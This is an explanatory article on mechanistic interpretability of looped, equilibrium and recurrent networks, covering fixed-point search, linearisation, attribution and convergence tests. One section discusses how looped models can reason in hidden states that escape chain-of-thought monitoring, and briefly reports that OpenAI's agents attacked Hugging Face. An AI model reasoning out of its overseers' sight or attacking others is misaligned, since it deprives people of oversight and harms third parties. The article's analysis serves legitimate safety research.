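# Interpreting neural networks that settle on an answer by iteration

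## Networks that settle, and the interpretability tools built for networks that do not

Most neural networks compute an answer in a single pass through a fixed stack of layers. A smaller number repeatedly apply one operation to their own internal state until the state stops changing or the run hits a step limit. Settling refers to this repeated updating. Some of these networks are decades old, and others are language models from 2026.

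Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a trained network's internal parts, as well as its behaviour, to work out how it computes its answers. They developed most of their present methods on transformers that make one pass through their layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists transferring these methods beyond transformers among the open problems. Settling networks are a good test of this because many of them contain ordinary transformer layers and differ from standard transformers mainly in how often those layers run.

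### One update map in place of many layers

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Together, these lists are the network's state. Each layer computes something from the state and adds the result to it. One part of the layer, attention, moves information between tokens, and the rest works on each token separately. A model with 44 layers has 44 separate sets of weights and uses each set once per pass. If zᵢ is the state after i layers, then zᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(zᵢ), where the subscript on f means that each layer applies a different function.

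A settling network repeatedly computes z ← f(z, x), applying f to the current state z and the input x and replacing z with the result. The function f is called the update map, and its weights stay the same throughout. Each application is an iteration, which papers also call a loop, recurrence or segment. The network receives the encoded input x again at every iteration, which is called input injection. Without it, the input could only set the starting state, and a map that drew all starting states to the same place would give the same answer for every input.

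An update map can settle on different values for the same input, depending on where it starts. Take the one-number map z ← tanh(2z + 0.3), where tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1, and 0.3 serves as the input. From z = 0, the values run 0.29, 0.71, 0.94, 0.97 and settle at 0.978. This is a fixed point, a state that the map leaves unchanged. From z = −0.5, the values run −0.60, −0.72, −0.81, −0.87 and settle at another fixed point, −0.908. A third fixed point, near −0.31, is unstable because the map is steep enough there that small distances from it grow. A start at −0.30 ends at 0.978, but a start at −0.32 ends at −0.908.

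An attractor is a fixed point, or a set of states, towards which nearby states move. Here 0.978 and −0.908 are attractors and −0.31 is not. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that end up there, so the unstable point at −0.31 divides the line into two basins, one above it and one below. The values on the way to an attractor (0.29, 0.71, 0.94) form the transient. All of this depends on the input. If the input rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the lower attractor and the unstable point vanish, and every starting state ends near 0.99.

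In a real network, z has thousands of components for each token, and an attractor can be more complicated than a point. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that also includes a cycle of states that the network repeats. If the map is contractive, meaning that it brings any two states closer together, it has a single fixed point and, as *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes, iteration reaches it from any starting state. The tanh map above is not contractive, so it can have two answers.

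### The families

**Looped transformers** apply the same block of transformer layers several times. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, a few ordinary layers (the prelude) encode the text, the shared block runs t times, a few more layers (the coda) process the result, and an output layer turns it into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Each iteration updates the usual transformer state. Input injection takes various forms. Parcae, a looped model described by the company Together AI, uses hₜ₊₁ = A hₜ + B e + R(hₜ, e), where h is the state, e is the encoded input, A and B are matrices, and R is the contribution of the transformer layers. The design does not guarantee that the state will stop changing. Most models stop after a number of iterations chosen by the developers, though some have an exit gate, a small learned component that estimates when to stop. The number can also vary during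 training. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) draws it at random for each training step, with target means of 4, 8 and 32.

**Deep equilibrium models** represent an input x by a fixed point, the state z* for which z* = f(z*; x). In *Deep Equilibrium Models*, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) observed that many deep networks with the same weights in every layer approach a fixed point as depth grows, and they built a model that solves for that point directly. A root-finding algorithm starts from zero and searches for the state at which f(z; x) − z is zero. It stops when that difference is smaller than a set tolerance or when it runs out of iterations, and an output layer computes the answer from the final state.

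Training a deep equilibrium model needs only the end point as well. For a loss ℓ and weights θ, the gradient is

∂ℓ/∂θ = (∂ℓ/∂z*) (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ,

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that says how a small change in one state changes the next, and every term refers to z*. The computer can therefore discard all the states on the way, which in the experiments of Bai and colleagues cut memory use by up to 88%.

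**Energy-based models** take an input and a candidate answer and return one number, the energy. Training makes the energy low for pairs that fit and high for pairs that do not. To make a prediction, the model computes the slope of the energy with respect to the candidate, adjusts the candidate slightly to lower the energy, and repeats. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, start from a random candidate and continue until the energy converges. The final candidate is the prediction. Hopfield networks are an older example of energy-based models.

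**Predictive coding networks**, which come from a theory of how the brain processes sensory data, have layers that predict one another's activity. *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning* (van Zwol, Jefferson and van den Broek, 2024) defines the energy as half the sum of the squared prediction errors. During training, the bottom layer is fixed to the data and the top layer to the correct label. The activities in between adjust until the energy reaches a minimum, and then the weights change. In discriminative networks, where predictions run from data to label, the label is absent at test time and the top layer's activity is the answer. One ordinary forward pass already gives the minimum, so a trained discriminative network behaves like a feedforward network.

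**Older recurrent networks** also reuse their weights, but they usually take in a new word at every step. Their state changes with the text, and nothing in particular makes it settle. The run ends when the text does, and an output layer reads the state after each word or after the last one. Some early versions held the input constant and let the activity converge, and Bai and colleagues count these among the forerunners of their model. People were interpreting recurrent networks long before transformers existed. According to Barez and colleagues, Jeffrey Elman plotted the path of a recurrent network's hidden state through a sentence in 1991, using principal component analysis (which finds the few directions in which data vary most), and other researchers in the 1990s extracted finite-state automata (small tables of states and transitions) from trained networks.

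Diffusion models also iterate, producing images by removing noise in many steps. But the noise schedule changes the update from one step to the next, so there is no single map whose fixed points one could study.

### How large they are

Until 2026, the looped language models that outsiders could examine were small. Huginn, trained from scratch by Jonas Geiping and colleagues in 2025, has 3.5 billion parameters. The Ouro models, described in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025), have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run four iterations. Nanbeige 4.2 3B, whose weights anyone can download, runs a stack of 22 layers twice, according to Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*. As of late 2026, the largest looped models described in a paper by their developers appear to be two from the Chinese company Meituan, with 69 and 51 billion parameters.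 Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. *Scaling Looped MoE Language Models under Matched Budgets* (2026) reports that, after a trillion training tokens, they beat non-looped models of equal budget by an average of 1.16 and 2.29 percentage points across four benchmarks.

Looped models are appealing because they get more capability from each stored weight. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares a looped model of 1.4 billion parameters with ordinary models trained on the same data. The looped model beat an ordinary model of the same size on all 12 benchmarks, including by 14 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Given the same computation per answer, it came close to an ordinary 3.9-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading comprehension, but it took 1.4 times as much computation to train.

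However, each iteration adds as much compute as running the same layers once more in a deeper network, which keeps the number of iterations low. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) gives training compute as proportional to L·D²·R for L stored layers of width D and R iterations, so going from one iteration to two takes as much compute as doubling the number of layers. In its experiments, the benefit of further iterations shrank quickly, and its model uses two. The Meituan paper recommends a shared block that makes up 25 to 35% of the total depth, which allows at most four iterations. Earlier designs ran 16 iterations, or more than 30.

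Model families defined by convergence have stayed smaller. *Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) still measures language modelling on WikiText-103, the collection of Wikipedia text that Bai and colleagues used in 2019, and aims to reduce the time iterative solving takes. In 2025, Gladstone and colleagues knew of no public energy-based foundation model. So the clearest cases of settling are in small networks, while the biggest models stop after a handful of iterations, whether or not they have settled, and a result found in one group needs to be tested separately in the other.

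### The standard tools

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to interpret a network. One is to take the network apart, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. The other is to start with a concept, such as the grammatical number of a noun, and look for where the network represents it.

A probe, which serves the second approach, is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from the network's internal state. They might record the state after layer 20 for thousands of sentences, label each sentence as having a singular or plural subject, and test how well a probe can tell the two apart. A good score shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of probes, which pick up correlations.

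A lens translates an intermediate state into the output words it makes most likely. The simplest one, the logit lens, passes the state after a middle layer straight to the output layer, skipping the layers in between. Applying it at every layer gives a sequence of provisional answers. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, because a middle layer may encode information in a form that the output layer cannot use directly.

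Activation patching tests which parts of a model's internal state cause its output. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". A researcher runs it on the same sentence about France, saves the state at one layer and one token, and inserts that state into the run about Italy. If the model now outputs "Paris", the inserted state carried the information that decided the answer. Repeating this across layers and tokens shows where that information travels.

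Individual neurons make poor units for interpreting a network, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual remedy is a feature dictionary. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a state of the first as a sum c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …. It has a large set of directions d, but only a few have a nonzero coefficient c for any one token. Many of these directions, called features, have a recognisable meaning, such as a topic or a programming error. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. A transcoder has the same sparse form, but it predicts a component's output from its input. Researchers can therefore substitute it for the component when they want to trace a computation through that part of the network.

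A circuit is a set of such parts, and the connections between them, that together do a recognisable job. A well-known example involves induction heads, which are attention components that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contained "Mrs Dalloway" earlier and now reaches "Mrs", an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and raises the score of "Dalloway". This works only if another attention component, in an earlier layer, has marked each word with the one before it. The explanation consists of the two parts and the order in which they run.

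### What settling strains

Accounts of this kind rest on an idea that Sharkey and colleagues state explicitly: "Different parts of the network learn different steps in the algorithm". In a one-pass transformer, each step has its own weights, so naming a layer also identifies a step in the computation. In Nanbeige, layer 5 runs as the fifth step and again as the twenty-seventh. Each execution is a virtual layer, and the two receive different states, so the same attention component may perform a different function in each. The label "layer 5" in a circuit diagram therefore doesn't specify which execution is meant. Training a sparse autoencoder on all of layer 5's outputs mixes two stages of the computation, and editing the layer's weights changes both.

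Lenses and patching maps also rely on the assumption that depth marks progress. In an ordinary model, layer 30 comes after ten more distinct operations than layer 20, and researchers usually read the sequence of layers as a path from the question to the answer. In a settling network, the states at iterations 20 and 30 may be identical, or may be two points on a cycle. Further iterations can also make the answers worse. Yang and colleagues ran Ouro-1.4B past its usual four iterations and found that by the eighth its accuracy on GSM8K had dropped 20.47% from the peak. In a deep equilibrium model, the intermediate states are the successive guesses of a root-finding algorithm rather than layers, and a different algorithm would reach the same fixed point through different guesses.

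Each layer of an ordinary transformer adds its result to a running sum, so the final state still contains contributions from every layer, and one can try to separate them. A converged state need not keep any record of the steps that led to it. In the tanh example, runs that started at 0 and 0.9 both end at 0.978, so nobody could tell from the final value where a run started. How much this matters for language models depends on whether they converge. A model that stops after two iterations probably still has much of its transient in the state it passes to the output layer.

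### Reasoning that nobody writes down

The subject became pressing for AI safety in 2026. Language models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which they take in again as further input. Developers read this text to catch misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this an opportunity that may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. A looped model can do more work in its hidden state before it writes anything. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used looping, under the name of recurrent depth, in its model Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Hashim (2026), in *What’s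 neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, argues that if this is true, Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. Several critics quoted by Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Kahn also quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, who called OpenAI's use of the technique "potentially reckless" and pointed out that written reasoning had been among the few means of reconstructing how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face that July. Looping is only one reason models may write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better also reason better without written steps, that some changes of architecture add to this, and that monitoring will probably get harder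 as models improve. If a model writes down less of its reasoning, a monitor has to get more of it from the hidden states.

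## Finding fixed points and linearising the network around them

The states where a settling network can stop are an obvious place to start when working out what it computes. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, developed tools for studying these states in recurrent networks trained on small memory tasks. They find the points where the state moves slowly or not at all, replace the network near each point with a linear system, and study that system.

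### Searching for points where the state stands still

Running a network until it converges finds only its attractors and misses much of what decides the answer. The map z ← tanh(2z + 0.3) from the previous section has an unstable fixed point near −0.31 that divides the two basins, but runs do not converge to it. Because the state is a single number, running the map backwards would find this point. Larger networks also have saddles, which pull the state in along most directions and push it away along a few, so a run drifts away from them whether it goes forwards or backwards.

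Sussillo and Barak therefore turned the search into a minimisation. For a network that updates in discrete steps, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, gives the quantity to minimise as

q(z) = ½‖f(z, x) − z‖².

The quantity q is half the squared distance that one iteration moves the state z. It is zero at every fixed point, stable or not, and positive everywhere else. Starting from a given state, an optimiser adjusts z to lower q until it can make no more progress. The weights stay fixed, and the optimiser's path is unrelated to the path the network would take.

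Because q has many local minima, one search is not enough. Sussillo and Barak ran each network on its task, recorded its states, and started hundreds of searches from a random sample of them, so that the searches stayed close to states the network actually visits. If a search reduces q to the optimiser's numerical tolerance, its end point is a fixed point; if q stops falling above that tolerance, the end point is a nonzero local minimum of speed, which they call a ghost. The searches may still miss some fixed points.

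Ghosts, the slow regions left behind when fixed points disappear, can matter as much as fixed points. At an input of 0.6, the tanh map no longer has its lower attractor, but the state still slows down near the attractor's old position. A run from −1 reaches −0.75 after four iterations, −0.59 after eight and 0.99 after fifteen, whereas a run from 0 reaches 0.99 after three. Minimising q finds the slow point near −0.74, where an iteration moves the state by only 0.03. Anyone who stopped the run from −1 after four iterations would take −0.75 for a settled answer, although the map has no fixed point there.

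### Reading the eigenvalues

Close to a fixed point z*, one iteration turns a small deviation δ into roughly Jδ, where J is the Jacobian at z*. An eigenvector of J is a direction that J only rescales, by a factor λ, the eigenvalue, so k iterations multiply a deviation along that direction by λᵏ. If |λ| is well below 1, the deviation shrinks quickly. If |λ| is close to 1, the deviation persists, so the direction can serve as memory. If |λ| is above 1, the deviation grows and the state moves away from z*. If λ is complex, the state also rotates. The time constant 1/|ln|λ|| is the number of iterations it takes for the deviation to change by a factor of e, which is 1.4 for an eigenvalue of 0.5 and about 100 for 0.99.

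For the tanh map, J is the slope, which is 0.09 at 0.978, 0.35 at −0.908 and 1.81 at −0.31. One iteration therefore shrinks a small error to about a tenth of its size near the upper attractor and about a third near the lower one, and nearly doubles it near the unstable point.

The same interpretation explained a network of 1,000 neurons that Sussillo and Barak had trained to remember three bits. Each of its three outputs had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input. The search found 26 fixed points from 600 starting states. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and 16 were saddles between the memories, each with a single unstable direction. The remaining two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To check that the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak gave it input pulses of increasing strength. Stronger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle,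 until one was strong enough to move it into the next memory. This test is better evidence than the map of fixed points alone, because a network can have fixed points that play no part in its task.

They also trained a network of 100 neurons to output the average of the last two pulses, which requires it to hold two numbers. The search returned a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points on it. The state drifted along the sheet so slowly that the drift was visible only in runs of 1,000 seconds, while a normal trial took about 30. Training had not produced a permanent memory, which a 30-second task doesn't require.

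A third network of theirs most resembles today's settling networks, because its input stayed constant during the run. It had to produce a sine wave at whichever of 51 frequencies the input specified. Each input created its own fixed point. The linear system around that point predicted the right frequency, even though the oscillation took place far from the point.

In most recurrent networks the input keeps changing, which complicates the analysis. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) applies the method to networks that classify users' requests. It finds the fixed points for a constant input, linearises around them, and then studies how a changing input alters the dynamics. The last step is unnecessary for a settling network that receives the same x at every iteration. But each new x defines a new map, so the search for fixed points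 has to be repeated.

### Sentiment classification and the line attractor

The best-known application to language is by Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained four kinds of recurrent network to read a review word by word and classify it as positive or negative. One was a plain ("vanilla") network, and the other three, the LSTM, the GRU and the update gate RNN, use learned gates to control what the state keeps. They trained each kind separately on three datasets: 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 user reviews from Yelp, and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

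The activity of single neurons looked like noise, but two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variance in states pooled from 1,000 test reviews, far more than in untrained networks. The researchers then placed the LSTM in random states typical of its normal operation and gave it no further input. Within a few steps its state had almost stopped changing, so it must usually be close to a fixed point while it reads.

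Minimising q with the input set to zero, which is close to the average word, gave about 500 points per architecture with q below 10⁻⁸. These points lay along a curve that ran in the direction the output layer reads. They form an approximate line attractor, a row of states where the network can rest. "Amazing" pushes the state towards one end, "horrible" pushes it towards the other, and a neutral word hardly moves it. The state stays where it is between pushes, so its position along the line is a running total of the evidence.

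The eigenvalues fit this account. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, deviations along the slowest direction lasted about 1,000 words, those along the next two lasted about 100, and all others faded sooner. Since Yelp reviews average about 175 words, only a few directions can carry information from the start of a review to its end.

To explain single words, Maheswaranathan and colleagues split the Jacobian into its eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue λₐ has a right eigenvector rₐ and a left eigenvector ℓₐ, and in a network like this the two usually point in different directions. If Jᵢₙ is the matrix of derivatives with respect to the input, a word x that the network read k words before the end changes the final state by about

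Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐ · Jᵢₙ x).

The product in brackets is a single number that measures how strongly the word affects mode a. The right eigenvector gives the direction in which the word moves the state, and λₐᵏ is the fraction of that effect that remains. For the slowest mode λ is about 1, so the network retains an early word's effect almost as much as a recent one's. The researchers computed the bracketed number for 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. Positive and negative words gave large values of opposite sign, and neutral words gave values near zero. The right eigenvector pointed along the line of fixed points.

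All four architectures showed this pattern on all three datasets, except for a vanilla network on Yelp that had an unstable oscillation. The explanation is still incomplete, because a network that only adds up word weights ignores word order and does no more than logistic regression on word counts, a much simpler model. On Yelp the GRU scored 95.84% and the word-count model 93.37%, and the researchers suspect that some undiscovered mechanism for phrases such as "not bad" accounts for the difference. On IMDB, though, the word-count model scored 88.53%, higher than all four networks, so there may be little more to explain on that dataset.

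The linear approximation also has a limited range. Taken around the nearest fixed point, it predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of around 10%. Over many steps these errors added up until its trajectory separated from the LSTM's, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3% of the LSTM's performance, so the drop evidently comes from errors in the approximation rather than from using a linear model.

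### When the linear picture can be trusted

The Hartman–Grobman theorem provides mathematical support for the method. A fixed point of a map is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of the map's Jacobian at that point has absolute value 1. The theorem guarantees that the network and its linearisation behave in qualitatively the same way near such a point, but it doesn't give the size of the region where this holds.

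At a fixed point that is not hyperbolic, the linearisation can be wrong. When the input of the tanh map is about 0.533, the lower attractor and the unstable point merge at −0.71, where the slope is exactly 1. A state slightly below this point creeps up to it, and a state slightly above moves off towards the upper attractor, but the linear system predicts that either displacement will stay constant. A line attractor has an eigenvalue near 1, so the theorem offers the least support where the method has been most successful. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) acknowledges the problem but reports that it has not caused serious trouble in practice.

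Smith and colleagues were more concerned about practical drawbacks. The standard procedure needs a separate search after training, gives no rule for which fixed point to use at a given state, and accumulates errors. They therefore train the network together with a linear counterpart. A small auxiliary network takes the current state and returns a point to linearise around, and the linear system computes its next state using the main network's Jacobian at that point. The training loss includes one penalty that grows if the chosen point is not a fixed point of the main network and another that grows if the two systems diverge. On the tasks they tried, the linear system could follow whole sequences with less error than the standard method makes when predicting one step at a time.

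Joint training can change the network one wanted to understand. On a version of the three-bit task, an ordinary GRU had stable points for the memories and saddles between them. The jointly trained GRU had no saddles, and its eight points were only marginally stable, with two or three eigenvalues close to 1. The same thing happened when joint training started from the ordinary GRU's trained weights. On a second task, which required adding up one of two noisy signals, the solution stayed much the same. The technique can therefore build networks that are easier to analyse, but results obtained with it may not hold for a network already trained without it.

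Even at a hyperbolic point, eigenvalues alone can mislead. They govern what happens in the long run, whereas a deviation can grow first and shrink later. Take a two-component system with the Jacobian

J = [0.15 3; 0 0.15],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both eigenvalues are 0.15. But a deviation of size 1 in the second component becomes a deviation of about 3 after one iteration, 0.9 after two and 0.2 after three. The largest singular value of J measures the greatest possible stretch in a single iteration. When it is much larger than the spectral radius (the largest absolute eigenvalue), the matrix is strongly non-normal.

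*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) measured how deviations from fixed points evolve in a trained image classifier, the Continuous Thought Machine, which updates 4,096 neurons for 50 steps while attending to fixed image features. The median spectral radius was 0.15, so deviations eventually shrink quickly. However, the median largest singular value was 3.2, and the highest was 74, so deviations in some directions can grow before they shrink. Testing stability with random disturbances would have missed this growth, because a deviation in an average direction shrank to 0.07 of its size. Most of the effect came from training. Two smaller models of the same design, trained on easier images, mostly did not stretch deviations. Researchers have also begun to measure spectral radii in looped language models, where a small radius likewise does not rule out initial growth.

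This classifier keeps a memory that changes at every step, so its update map changes too. Hannagan froze the memory at a given step and iterated the resulting map until it converged, which it did in 3,055 of 3,072 cases. Another 3,456 runs from random states and from other images' states revealed no second attractor. As the memory changes, the fixed point moves and the state follows one step behind, at an average distance of 5.9 from the previous fixed point and 41.4 from the current one. The fixed points were also slightly more informative than the states. After the first step, a probe choosing among 50 classes identified the image correctly 82% of the time from the fixed point and 79% from the state. In this network, then, fixed-point search shows where the state is about to go.

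### Slow manifolds, and different networks that solve one task

Almost any change to the weights, however small, breaks the continuous row of fixed points that makes up an exact line attractor. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) perturbed a six-neuron model of the fruit fly's sense of direction, which stores a heading as a position on a ring of fixed points. This left anywhere from 2 to 12 isolated fixed points in place of the ring. Training never finds the exact weights, so this fragility seems to count against line and ring attractors as explanations of trained networks.

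But Neil Fenichel proved that a nearby ring remains after a small enough perturbation if the state returns to the original ring much faster than it moves along it. This condition is called normal hyperbolicity. The points on the new ring are no longer all fixed, but a state on the ring stays there and moves slowly, so the ring is called a slow manifold. In practice, one checks the condition by looking for a gap between the eigenvalues near 1 and all the others. Linearisation probably worked on the sentiment networks despite their eigenvalues near 1 because the fast directions were hyperbolic and the state hardly drifted along the slow one over the length of a review.

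Ságodi and colleagues then trained vanilla networks, LSTMs and GRUs of three sizes to keep track of an angle. Every solution contained a slow manifold with the shape the task required, usually a ring. The number and position of the fixed points on it varied widely, and some networks had cycles instead. Over the 256 steps used in training, the memory error stayed below the elapsed time multiplied by the highest speed on the ring. Beyond 256 steps, networks that had performed equally well could perform very differently, because each state eventually drifted to the nearest fixed point and some networks had far fewer fixed points than others.

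Other recent work supports looking beyond exact fixed points. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes a decision-making network whose one-dimensional slow manifold still carried the decision after an unstable fixed point on it had disappeared. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) reports ghosts, which are slow regions without an exact fixed point, in networks trained on working-memory tasks. This is relevant to looped models that stop after a few iterations, because a slow region can hold the state for the whole run.

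Researchers disagree about whether networks trained on the same task end up with the same mechanism. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* reports that their weights differ but the arrangement of their fixed points is conserved. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found the opposite in networks that switch between rhythms, where different random initial weights led to structurally different solutions for the same task and loss. Part of the disagreement is about what to compare, since two of Ságodi and colleagues' networks may have 4 and 12 fixed points and still do the same thing on the same ring. But the rhythm networks differed in the mechanism itself, so we can't assume that an analysis of one trained network applies to another.

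### From the settled state back to the input

So far the Jacobian has described what happens when something disturbs the state. To explain an answer by its input, one needs to know how the fixed point itself moves when the input changes. At a fixed point, z* = f(z*, x). Differentiate both sides with respect to x. On the right, x acts directly and also through z*, which gives

dz*/dx = J (dz*/dx) + ∂f/∂x,

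and therefore

dz*/dx = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x.

This is the implicit function theorem applied to a network. It requires I − J to be invertible, which means that no eigenvalue of J may equal 1. *DEFlow* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with equilibrium models, states the invertibility condition explicitly. The theorem that Bai and colleagues use to train deep equilibrium models covers derivatives with respect to the input as well as the weights, and it holds regardless of which root-finding algorithm produced z*.

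If the spectral radius is below 1, the inverse equals the sum I + J + J² + …, which has a direct interpretation. The last injection of x contributes ∂f/∂x to the final state. The injection before that has passed through one more iteration and contributes J ∂f/∂x, the one before that J² ∂f/∂x, and so on. In the sentiment network a word came in once and left a single term of this kind. In a settling network the input comes in at every iteration and the terms add up. In terms of eigenvectors, the total is

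Σₐ rₐ (ℓₐ · ∂f/∂x) / (1 − λₐ).

As before, the left eigenvectors determine which parts of the input matter, but each mode now has a multiplier of 1/(1 − λₐ), which is 2 for an eigenvalue of 0.5 and 100 for 0.99.

Attribution methods assign each part of the input a share of the responsibility for an output, and the simplest ones use the derivative of an output score s. For a settled network, let g be the derivative of s with respect to z*. The attribution is u ∂f/∂x, where the row vector u solves u = g + uJ. One can find u by starting from u = g and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side. Each substitution takes one backward pass through a single iteration and doesn't require writing out J, which would have about 17 trillion entries for 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each. z* doesn't have to be exact either, because the error in the derivative is at most proportional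 to the error in the fixed point, according to *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* (2021).

An alternative that takes less compute is to leave out the inverse and use ∂f/∂x alone, which means differentiating only the last iteration. *JFB* (2021) proposed this for training networks defined by a fixed point, and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small puzzle-solving network, also trains with a one-step gradient. Bolte, Pauwels and Vaiter (2023) bounded the error in *One-step differentiation of iterative algorithms*. If one iteration shrinks every difference between states to at most a fraction ρ of its size, the error of the one-step derivative at the fixed point is at most ρ/(1 − ρ) times the size of ∂f/∂x. That is 11% for ρ = 0.1 and 900% for ρ = 0.9. Because the bound depends on the greatest stretch in a single iteration and not on the spectral radius, it gives no guarantee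 for a network like the one Hannagan studied, where that stretch is usually above 1.

The tanh map reaches the bound exactly. At x = 0.527, its lower attractor is at −0.75 and the slope there is 0.875. The true sensitivity is 0.4375/(1 − 0.875) = 3.5, while the one-step value is 0.4375. The difference is seven times the one-step value, which matches the bound of 0.875/(1 − 0.875) = 7. Differentiating the last k iterations is a compromise. *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025) notes that its error falls exponentially with k under suitable assumptions. How large k must be depends on the slope. Three iterations recover 96% of the lower attractor's sensitivity at x = 0.3 but only 33% at x = 0.527, where recovering more than 90% takes 18 iterations.

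An underestimate may do little harm in training, where the gradient only has to point roughly downhill, but it is more serious in an explanation because the one-step value can rank the inputs in the wrong order. Suppose one word has a direct effect of 5 on a direction that decays in one step (λ = 0), another has a direct effect of 1 on a direction with λ = 0.9, and the output depends equally on both directions. The one-step attribution is five times larger for the first word, but at equilibrium the first word contributes 5 and the second contributes 10.

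Even the exact derivative is valid only as long as the fixed point exists. The lower attractor of the tanh map vanishes at x of about 0.533. Extrapolating from x = 0.527 with the sensitivity of 3.5 predicts a state of about −0.73 at x = 0.534, but the state settles at 0.99. The sensitivity grows without limit as x approaches the critical value, so a very large sensitivity is a sign that the answer may be about to jump, though it doesn't show where. At the unstable fixed point, the same formula gives the rate at which the boundary between the two basins moves as the input rises, which is −1.12 at x = 0.3. For a run that starts near the boundary, this rate is more useful than the sensitivity of either attractor, because moving the boundary can change which answer the network gives.

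Strongly attracting fixed points do not guarantee that a network is robust to small changes in its input. After a small disturbance to its state, the network returns to the same fixed point, but a change to the input moves the fixed point itself. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) reports that researchers expected deep equilibrium models to be robust, but tests showed otherwise. It also notes that many robustness tests had searched for harmful input changes with approximate gradients, so some models may have looked robust because the attacks were weak. One-step gradients are an obvious candidate for this kind of error because they can badly understate sensitivity, as they do at x = 0.527.

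If a model stops before it converges, the equilibrium formula applies to an answer the model never reached. The right derivative comes from differentiating through every iteration that ran. Bolte and colleagues call this automatic differentiation, and its memory use grows with each iteration. In the tanh map at x = 0.527, a run that starts at −1 and stops after four iterations ends at −0.81 with a sensitivity of 0.72, about a fifth of the equilibrium value. Differentiating through every iteration is practical for the largest looped language models, which run only two or four, and it requires no assumption about convergence.

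## Whether trained language models reach a fixed point

The methods of the previous section explain a network only if its state comes close to a fixed point. Developers train most looped language models only to predict the next token after some number of iterations, and that objective doesn't require the state to stop changing. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the state stops changing anyway in four models.

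Three of the four models (Ouro 1.4B, Huginn and Parcae 770M) had a loop from the start of training. The fourth, a retrofitted Llama, began as Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary transformer from Meta. Other researchers turned some of its middle layers into a loop and trained it further. The models also differ in normalisation, which rescales a token's list of numbers to a standard size. All four normalise the input to each layer, but only Ouro and Huginn also normalise the running state.

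| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Iterations in training | Input injection | Normalises the running state | Converges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | no | after each iteration | no |
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 on average | yes | inside every layer | yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | yes | no | yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 on average | yes | no | yes |

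### Three models converge and one drifts

Blayney and colleagues gave each model 256 random GSM8K problems with their solutions and applied the shared block 128 times. For each layer in the block, they took the state after the 128th iteration as the approximate fixed point and measured how far each earlier state was from it. The distance fell rapidly and stayed low in Huginn, the retrofitted Llama and Parcae, but Ouro's state kept drifting.

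The distance has to be zero at the 128th iteration in any model, so the evidence for convergence is how early it falls. The size of each step is a less reliable sign. Ouro's steps also became small, although its state never reached a fixed point. For example, if a state's successive steps are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it moves by less than 0.01 per iteration after the hundredth, but its total movement grows without limit.

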